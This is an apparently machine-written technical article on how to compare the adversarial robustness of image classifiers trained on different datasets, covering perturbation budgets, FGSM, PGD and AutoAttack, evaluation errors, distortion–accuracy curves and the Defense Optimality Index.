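# Comparing the adversarial robustness of models trained on different datasets

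## What it means for one training set to give a more robust model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, because the alteration to a picture can be too small for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an early demonstration in which shifting the colour values of a photograph by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

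How easily a model fails in this way depends on its architecture and training procedure, and may also depend on the images it learned from. Suppose we train one network design twice from scratch, once on set A and once on set B. Set A might be the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten categories, and set B the same photographs plus a million generated images. We can't say which model withstands attack better, or whether the data is the reason, until we specify what the attacker may do.

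### Threat models and budgets

A perturbation, written δ, is the change an attacker makes to an image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (what the attacker may change and by how much). The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The guide recommends assuming that the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, which is called the white-box setting. A model that survives a fully informed attacker also survives a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold.

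Capabilities usually come down to a limit on the size of δ, and a norm is a rule for measuring that size. Most work uses one of these two:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that the threat model permits. Researchers rescale colour values from the 0 to 255 range used in image files to a 0 to 1 range, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the original 255 steps.

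An ℓ2 budget limits the total size of the perturbation. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that some values may then change a lot while others barely change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its full range, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps of 1/255 each. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every value by 8 steps, for an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Scores under one norm therefore cannot be converted into scores under the other.

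*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, limits perturbations to an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 or an ℓ2 size of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and to an ℓ∞ size of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It takes these limits from earlier researchers, who chose them so that a perturbed image should still show the same thing.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when the attacker may perturb each one within the budget. For a model f and n test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ,

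$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

where xᵢ + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum makes the measure a worst case: a single damaging perturbation within the budget is enough to lose the image, however many harmless ones surround it. At ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy, and as ε grows the value can only fall or stay level. A robust accuracy at 8/255 is thus one point on a whole curve, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) stresses.

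Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, and intractable in practice, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead search for damaging perturbations and count the images on which the search succeeds.

### FGSM and PGD

During training, a loss function L measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. An attacker can take the gradient with respect to the image and leave the weights alone. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

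$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights. FGSM moves every colour value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The paper explains why such a crude step works by starting with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. Each change is small, but the total grows with the number of inputs. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a linear classifier with two categories, FGSM finds the change of at most ε per input that raises the loss the most. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

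A deep network is only roughly linear, so one long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region after each step. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each colour value to its permitted range. If ε is 8 colour levels and α is 2, a value that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Four upward steps bring it to 108, and the projection cancels a fifth. A value that starts at 3 can range only from 0 to 11, because colour values can't be negative. Testers often start the search from a random point inside the region and may repeat it from several such points.

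*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tests one CIFAR-10 model against both attacks at ℓ∞ 8/255. The model's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Because the model and the budget stayed the same, the ten-point drop from FGSM to 20-step PGD comes entirely from the more thorough search.

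### AutoAttack

A tester can choose PGD's settings badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy, as causes of failure. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant causes this without changing any of its answers.

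Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first is Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

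AutoAttack then runs the same algorithm with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong categories:

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

In this formula, z_y is the model's score for the right category, z_t is its score for the target, and the denominator uses the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the ratio, which prevents the failure described above. The third attack, FAB, also targets nine categories, but it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes, checks the model's scores, and stops after 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

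Three of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show that the variety matters. One model comes from Mądry's group, and the other two use defences by Xiao and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues. The figures are percentage accuracies at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
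| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

FAB did not fool Xiao's model on any image, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the accuracy of Pang's, but the accuracy of both models fell sharply under another attack in AutoAttack. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for 48 of 49 models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. It is still commonly used, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) chose it because it is a popular benchmark.

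### Why a weak attack flatters a model

Every attack tests only some of the perturbations within the budget. Finding a damaging one proves that the image is not robust, but an attack can miss one that exists. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that errors in a robustness test always make the model look more robust than it is, whereas ordinary test error on held-out images is an unbiased estimate. They call the gap between the measured and the true risk "obscurity", and found that it can be very large. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, scored 75% on CIFAR-10 against the attack in its original evaluation and under 10% against a stronger one. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues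 scored only 47% in its original tests, but AutoAttack later put it at 44.04%. The original tests would therefore have wrongly ranked PixelDefend as the more robust of the two.

This matters a good deal for set A against set B. The measured difference between the two models equals the true difference plus the difference between their two gaps. If the attack falls equally far short on both, the error cancels. Nothing guarantees that it does, because training data alone can produce gradient masking, a state in which a model's gradients mislead the attack though damaging perturbations exist. Models also vary in how far they collapse as the attack gets more steps, which *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studied across 42 pretrained vision networks. ("Budget" in that title means the number of attack steps, not ε.)

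Some checks expose a failing attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes, and raising ε until accuracy falls to chance. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so if a model still does better than chance there, this suggests the test is flawed. An attack with many steps should also lower accuracy more than an attack with one. In the original evaluation of the Sabre defence, accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM, and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists this among the evaluation's flaws.

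Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer on particular images. This bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, but when it is tight it can settle a comparison. Croce and Hein mention an MNIST model with a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% at ℓ∞ 0.3, and their attacks cut the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues to 88.50% at the same budget. Since an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, the first model is provably more robust on those test images at that budget. Comparisons of training sets seldom come with this kind of evidence.

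### A budget in the wrong units

A mistake in the units of ε can make a model look more robust than it is, just as a weak attack can. Most training code standardises each image before the network receives it, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the tester applies the limit of 8/255 after the division, the underlying colour value can move by only 8/255 × 0.25 = 2/255. The published table then lists a limit of 8/255, although the attack used only a quarter of that. The correct limit on the standardised values is (8/255) ÷ 0.25 = 32/255. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, states the general rule of defining the budget on raw pixels and then dividing both ε and the step size by the standard deviation.

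An error of this size can change the result of a comparison. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 model at two budgets and found robust accuracy of 47.97% at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. Comparisons between training sets carry an additional risk because each model's inputs are usually standardised with the standard deviation of its own training set. If set A has a standard deviation of 0.25 and set B one of 0.20, a limit of 8/255 on standardised values allows pixel changes of up to 2/255 for the first model and 1.6/255 for the second. The model trained on set B, which has lower contrast, would face the weaker attack, and readers could not tell this from the table of results.

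Some older ε values also use a different scale. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ε as 0.007 for their GoogLeNet picture, which is one step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's own conversion. On a 0-to-1 scale, one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Their CIFAR-10 result at ε = 0.1 is also for preprocessed images.

Mistakes can also favour the attacker. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent* (2025) describes an attack whose individual perturbations each stayed within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but accumulated over iterations until the total exceeded it, an error the attack's researchers acknowledged. Measuring the finished images guards against this. For *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the researchers attacked raw pixels, projected at every step and found that none of the 120,000 attacked images exceeded 8/255. They also found that 6.1% of the images were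 identical to the originals once saved in 8-bit form, so the attack had no effect on them. Clipping also shrinks perturbations, though less severely, because a black pixel cannot get any darker. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore reports the perturbation sizes after clipping alongside the nominal budgets.

### Standard and adversarial training

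Standard training fits the network to the images as given. Adversarial training perturbs the images with an attack at every step and fits the network to the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the examples PGD returns. For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, so each weight update needed seven extra gradient computations.

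Standard and adversarial training give very different models. After standard training, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% under FGSM at ℓ∞ 0.3. After adversarial training, the same design had 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The attack used in training also matters, since networks trained on large FGSM perturbations learned to handle FGSM but had no resistance to PGD.

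The claim that set B gives a more robust model can mean that B improves the outcome of adversarial training, where the procedure already supplies most of the robustness, or that B gives robustness under standard training, where all of it has to come from the images. A result for one procedure is no evidence about the other. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) pursued the second, more ambitious claim in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* by editing the training images.

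### One test set or two

Tsilivis and colleagues changed only the training images and measured every model on the original test set. This design is easier to interpret because all the models are tested on the same images with the same labels, an ε of 8/255 allows the same amount of visible distortion for each, and a tester can compare the models' failures image by image.

Other studies ask whether one sort of image, such as digits, leads to more robust models than another, such as photographs of objects. Each model then needs test images of its own sort, so the models no longer share a test set. Mądry and colleagues' robust accuracies of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable, because the first is for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and the second for 8/255, about a tenth of that. Using the same budget for both would not make the tasks equally hard either. Carlini and colleagues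 remark that people can often still read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

Image size also complicates comparisons under norms that sum over the whole image. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) notes that an average change of b per colour value gives a total of 3HWb for an image of height H and width W. That is 3,072b for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528b, or 49 times as much, at 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet. An equal total therefore means a far smaller average change per value in the larger image.

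Clean accuracies usually differ too. A model that starts at 99% can lose more accuracy under attack than one that starts at 70%, so researchers normalise, for instance by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses a normalised measure over a range of budgets and warns that it can be misleading when its assumptions fail. Most of those assumptions are unnecessary when the models share a test set.

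### Holding everything else fixed

Measuring a dataset's effect on robustness requires keeping the architecture, training recipe and attack the same. Architecture matters because a model needs a larger network to be robust than to be accurate on unperturbed images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks under adversarial training with PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image. Two training sets compared on such a network would appear equally poor. Public rankings rarely isolate the effect of the data. In an early RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, the first and third places went to models from the same paper, with robust accuracies of 66.56% and 64.58%. Only the first is marked as using extra data, but the networks also differ in depth, so the two-point gap can't be attributed to the data alone.

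When two training sets differ in size, their models can't be trained with exactly the same recipe. If set B has twenty times as many images as set A, an equal number of passes through the data gives the model from B twenty times as many weight updates, while an equal number of updates means it trains on each image one-twentieth as often. Either choice is defensible if the researchers report it. Results also vary by chance, both in training and in the choice of test images. On 1,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a two-point gap between A and B may be due to chance.

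Fixing the attack means testing both models under the same threat model and with the same computing effort. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list uneven computing effort among the faults that bias published robustness tests, along with mismatched models and unverified attack code. The tester can still go beyond one standard attack. If the model from set B looks suspiciously strong and the tester designs an adaptive attack, one made for that particular model, the model from set A should face an equally determined attempt. Carlini and colleagues advise running every attack on every model and counting a model as failing on an image if any attack succeeds, which rules out the unhelpful finding that A is better against one attack and B against another.

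## Thirty robust models ranked at one budget and at all budgets

Two models can swap ranks when the attack budget changes, even if the attack and images stay the same. *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, measures how much this happens among 30 published models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. For each model, the researchers attacked 1,000 test images under the ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms. The ℓ0 norm counts how many colour values the attacker changes.

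The 30 models differ in architecture, training method and training data, so the study can't isolate the effect of any dataset. It is still relevant to comparing datasets because it shows how much a ranking can depend on the budget, regardless of why the models differ.

### Building a distortion–accuracy curve

A distortion–accuracy curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Papers also call it a robustness curve or a robustness–perturbation curve. The simplest way to define it starts from single images. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify test image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model already gets the image wrong. The image survives a budget ε exactly when dᵢ is larger than ε, so

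$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d_i>\varepsilon\big]$$

This is the robust accuracy RA(ε) from the previous section, written so that one set of distances gives its value at every budget. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 2, 3, 7 and 9, in units of 1/255. Accuracy is then 80% on clean images, 60% at a budget of 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255.

Minimum-norm attacks search for these distances directly. One such attack in *Adversarial Frontiers* is a modified Auto-PGD, the step-size-adjusting attack inside AutoAttack. It first estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the network as linear near the image. For a linear model and the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the lead of the right category divided by the sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient. If the lead is 2 and the absolute values add up to 100, the estimate is 0.02, or about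 5/255. The attack then takes gradient steps within that radius. When it finds a misclassified image, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and otherwise it expands the radius. These adjustments get smaller during the search.

The other route is to run a fixed-budget attack many times. A tester can run it on a grid of budgets and join the points with straight lines. The researchers did this to get a curve from AutoAttack, using nine budgets spread over each model's range plus the standard one. A tester can also search separately for each image, as Dong, Fu and colleagues did in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* in 2020. For an image that breaks at 5.3/255, the attack succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255, so four runs place the distance between 5/255 and 6/255. This search is reliable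 only if an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. That is true of a perfect attack, because a larger budget permits everything a smaller one does, but a real attack can succeed at 5/255 and fail at 6/255.

By either route, the attack can only overestimate the distances, so a weak attack raises the measured curve above the true one.

To keep this error small, the study combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. A greedy procedure chose the combination, at each step giving more computation to the attack that improved the result most per query (one forward or backward pass through the network). The researchers used 17 of the models to build combinations limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and checked them on the other 13.

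Over the whole curve, the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 of those models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. At the standard budgets, the combination found robust accuracies 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's on average under ℓ2, and for one ImageNet model it cut the figure from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the most common threat model, AutoAttack's figures were 0.2 points lower on average, so it remains a good test at the standard budget.

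### How far the rankings move

The researchers ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets for each norm. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places somewhere in the range. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved at least two. Under ℓ∞, however, they report only one pair of models whose order reverses beyond the standard budget, the ImageNet models labeled I1 and I3. I3 leads by almost nine points at 4/255, but I1 overtakes it at larger budgets.

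These findings are compatible, partly because the figure of 17 comes from a different norm. The CIFAR-10 pool includes models trained against ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Under ℓ2, some of their curves start high and fall steeply, while others start lower and fall slowly, so they cross often.

The ranking plots also cover budgets below the standard one, whereas the count of one swapped pair covers only larger budgets. Near a budget of zero, the models rank almost as they do on clean images. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a model can start near the bottom and climb well before the budget reaches 4/255. If only one pair swaps places above 4/255, most of the movement among the ten ImageNet models must happen at smaller budgets. The paper's introduction attributes the reordering to budgets beyond the standard one, but its results section correctly describes it as occurring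 over the whole range.

Rankings also exaggerate small differences. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, seven of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%. A change of one or two points, which is within sampling error for 1,000 images, can move a model several places within this group.

### The area under the curve

A curve is awkward to rank by, so researchers often reduce it to the area underneath. For one image the curve is simple: its value is 1 up to the distance dᵢ and 0 from there on. The area up to a limit E is therefore dᵢ, or E if dᵢ is larger. Averaging over all images gives

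$$\int_0^{E}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(d_i,\,E)$$

The area is thus the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, with everything above E counted as E.

Suppose we train model A on one dataset and model B on another, and test both on the same images. Model A starts to fail on every image at 6/255. Model B starts to fail on half the images at 1/255 and on the other half at 12/255.

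| Model | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Area up to 8/255 | Area up to 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 6/255 | 6/255 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 4.5/255 | 6.5/255 |

A leads at 4/255 and B leads at 8/255. The area slightly favours B if we integrate the whole curve, but favours A if we stop at 8/255. The ranking changes when the stopping point E is 11/255, where B's average, (1 + 11)/2, equals A's 6. A tester who computes an area therefore still has to choose a budget at which to stop.

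Because the area is an average of distances, a few very resistant images can dominate it. If a model fails on 95 of 100 images at 2/255 and on the other five only at 100/255, its full area is (95 × 2 + 5 × 100)/100 = 6.9/255, which is larger than model A's 6/255. But this model gets only 5% of the images right at any budget between 2/255 and 100/255, including 4/255, where A still gets all of them right.

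The area also depends on clean accuracy as well as robustness. A model with 90% clean accuracy whose correctly classified images all first fail at 5/255 has an area of 4.5/255, and so does a model with 75% clean accuracy whose correctly classified images all first fail at 6/255. For this reason, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) warn in *AttackBench* against comparing raw areas between models.

They use areas for another purpose, to grade attacks against a fixed model. Their benchmark gives each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network and records the smallest perturbation it finds for each image. The best result over all the attacks gives the lowest known curve for that model. An attack's optimality is then

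$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\text{area}_{\text{best}}}$$

where ρ(0) is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the lowest known curve reaches zero. If clean accuracy is 90% and ε₀ is 20/255, the product is 18/255. With a best known area of 6/255 and 7.2/255 for the attack under test, the optimality is 10.8/12, or 90%.

Cinà and colleagues graded 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD with a search over budgets scored 97.5%, more than the best of the true minimum-norm attacks, so building a curve from a fixed-budget attack can work well. However, it took 712 seconds, while PDPGD, one of the minimum-norm attacks, took 285. The choice of software mattered even more. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored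 about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. Someone who tested a model trained on one dataset with the original code and a model trained on another with ART's version could easily mistake the gap between the two versions for a difference in robustness.

### The Defense Optimality Index

*Adversarial Frontiers* turns areas into a ranking of models. For each test image, it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These best distances describe an imaginary model, the defense frontier, that is as resistant on every image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model is its own area divided by the frontier's:

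$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the defense frontier}}$$

Both areas run up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, which is the largest distance that any model reaches on any image. No distance in the pool exceeds that limit, so the cut-off never applies, and the index reduces to a ratio of two averages:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_{g} d_i(g)}$$

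where g runs over the models in the pool. A few very resistant images therefore count in full.

A model's score depends on which models are in the pool. With only A and B from the example above, the frontier's average distance is 9/255, because A is best on half the images with 6/255 and B is best on the other half with 12/255. A scores 67% and B scores 72%. If we add a model C that withstands perturbations up to 20/255 on the images where A was best and misclassifies the others even without an attack, the frontier's average rises to 16/255. The scores become 38% for A, 41% for B and 63% for C, so A's score nearly halves although A is the same model. Adding models can't change the order of A and B, since every model's area is divided by the same number, but the ranking does depend on the attacks, the test images and the norm. The size of a score means little outside its pool, so an 84% on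 ImageNet can't be compared with an 84% on CIFAR-10.

The next table shows the index and robust accuracy at the standard budget for some of the 30 models, both calculated from the 12,000-query attacks. Places are out of 20 for CIFAR-10 (C) and out of 10 for ImageNet (I).

| Model | Trained against | Tested under | Robust accuracy, % (place) | DOI, % (place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | ℓ1 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 62.2 (14th) | 73.9 (3rd) |
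| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | ℓ2, 0.5 | 58.9 (15th) | 60.4 (7th) |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.3 (5th) | 59.5 (8th) |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 67.9 (1st) | 83.8 (2nd) |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.7 (3rd) | 87.7 (1st) |
| I3 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 54.1 (1st) | 75.0 (4th) |
| I9 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 54.0 (2nd) | 83.9 (1st) |
| I4 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 51.3 (4th) | 79.5 (3rd) |
| I1 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 45.3 (6th) | 74.1 (5th) |

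Under ℓ2, ranking by the index changes the order considerably. C8 climbs eleven places, and C9 passes C19 despite trailing it by more than eleven points at a budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, no model moves more than two places. Most of the models near the top there had the same kind of training, so the ranking at one budget predicted the ranking over the whole curve fairly well.

The same figures suggest that the count of one ℓ∞ reversal is too low. If a model trails at one budget but has the larger total area, its curve must be higher at some other budget, so the two curves cross. This applies to C6 and C4 on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet to I3 and each of I4, I9 and I10. I3 and I9 may be too close to count, since they differ by one image at 4/255, but I4 trails I3 by 28 images there. The figures don't show whether these crossings lie above or below the standard budget, but they do show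 that I3's first place depends on the choice of 4/255.

Rankings also change with the norm. C6 ranks first under ℓ∞, 16th under ℓ2, 14th under ℓ1 and 13th under ℓ0. Two ResNet-18 models show the effect of training more cleanly because they share the same small architecture. The one trained against ℓ2 ranks in the top two under both ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 12th under ℓ∞, and the one trained against ℓ∞ ranks ninth under ℓ∞ and 19th under ℓ0. If the models for two datasets were trained against different norms, comparing them at a single budget or by a single area can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training.

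### A warning from certified robustness

Researchers who prove robustness have for years used a very similar average, the average certified radius. Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The average certified radius is the mean of these distances over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero, and it equals the area under the certified accuracy curve.

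Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that gives every image the same answer can have an average radius as large as one likes, provided that the tester uses enough noisy copies. They illustrate this with two equally common categories and σ = 1, comparing that useless classifier with one that answers correctly on 90% of the noisy copies of every image:

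| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, same answer always | Average radius, 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order flips twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 the useless classifier always ranks higher. Easy images cause this, because with the usual 100,000 copies, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an image adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues then exploited this by training a CIFAR-10 model with a method that discarded hard images and concentrated on easy ones. It had the highest average radius of all the methods they compared. At σ = 1 its average radius was 0.844, compared with 0.534 for plain training with noise, but its accuracy with no perturbation was 42.0%, compared with 51.5%. They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii instead of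 the average radius.

The Defense Optimality Index has the same weakness in principle. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on a tenth of the test set, and no attack can change its answer on those images. Even if we cap their ℓ∞ distance at 255/255, the largest change possible, the average over the test set is 25.5/255. Dong and colleagues measured a median distance of about 9.4/255 for TRADES, a strong variant of adversarial training. The published pool contains no constant classifier, so this extreme case does not affect its rankings. A milder version could still affect a comparison of datasets if one training set produced a model that was very stable on a few easy categories and fragile on the others.

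### Earlier arguments for curves

The proposal to report whole curves is older than RobustBench. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) called the choice of ε and of the norm "somewhat arbitrary" and asked what it affects. For a linear classifier the norm matters little, because changing it only stretches or compresses the curve along the budget axis. With a curved decision boundary, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. In one example, they placed every data point at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabola that separates two categories. Under ℓ2 all the points fail at a budget of 1, while under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ they fail at different budgets.

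A year later, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, surveyed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences. Twelve reported results at a single budget, and only five examined budgets extensively. They also measured five published CIFAR-10 models that share the same small architecture. The figures below are robust accuracies under ℓ∞, converted from the paper's error rates.

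| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. A paper could truthfully report any of these results. The changes are too large to dismiss as noise, since adversarial training leads the provable method by 5 points at 1/255 but trails it by 19 points at 8/255.

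Risse and colleagues also proved that crossings can occur anywhere. For any two lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is better at every budget on one list and the second is better at every budget on the other. The construction uses points on a line, with one category far to the left and the other far to the right. One classifier puts its boundary near the left group and the other near the right group, so each has its own set of vulnerable points. By choosing how far those points lie from each boundary, we can put steps in the two curves wherever we like. The theorem shows only that such crossings are possible, but it means that we can't be sure how two classifiers rank between the tested budgets unless we also know something about the shape of the curves.

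On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the slope of the curves also changed at roughly the budget targeted in training. This would be expected if training pushed the decision boundary just past that budget for many images and no further. Testing only at the training budget would not have shown that the model's robustness ends almost immediately beyond it.

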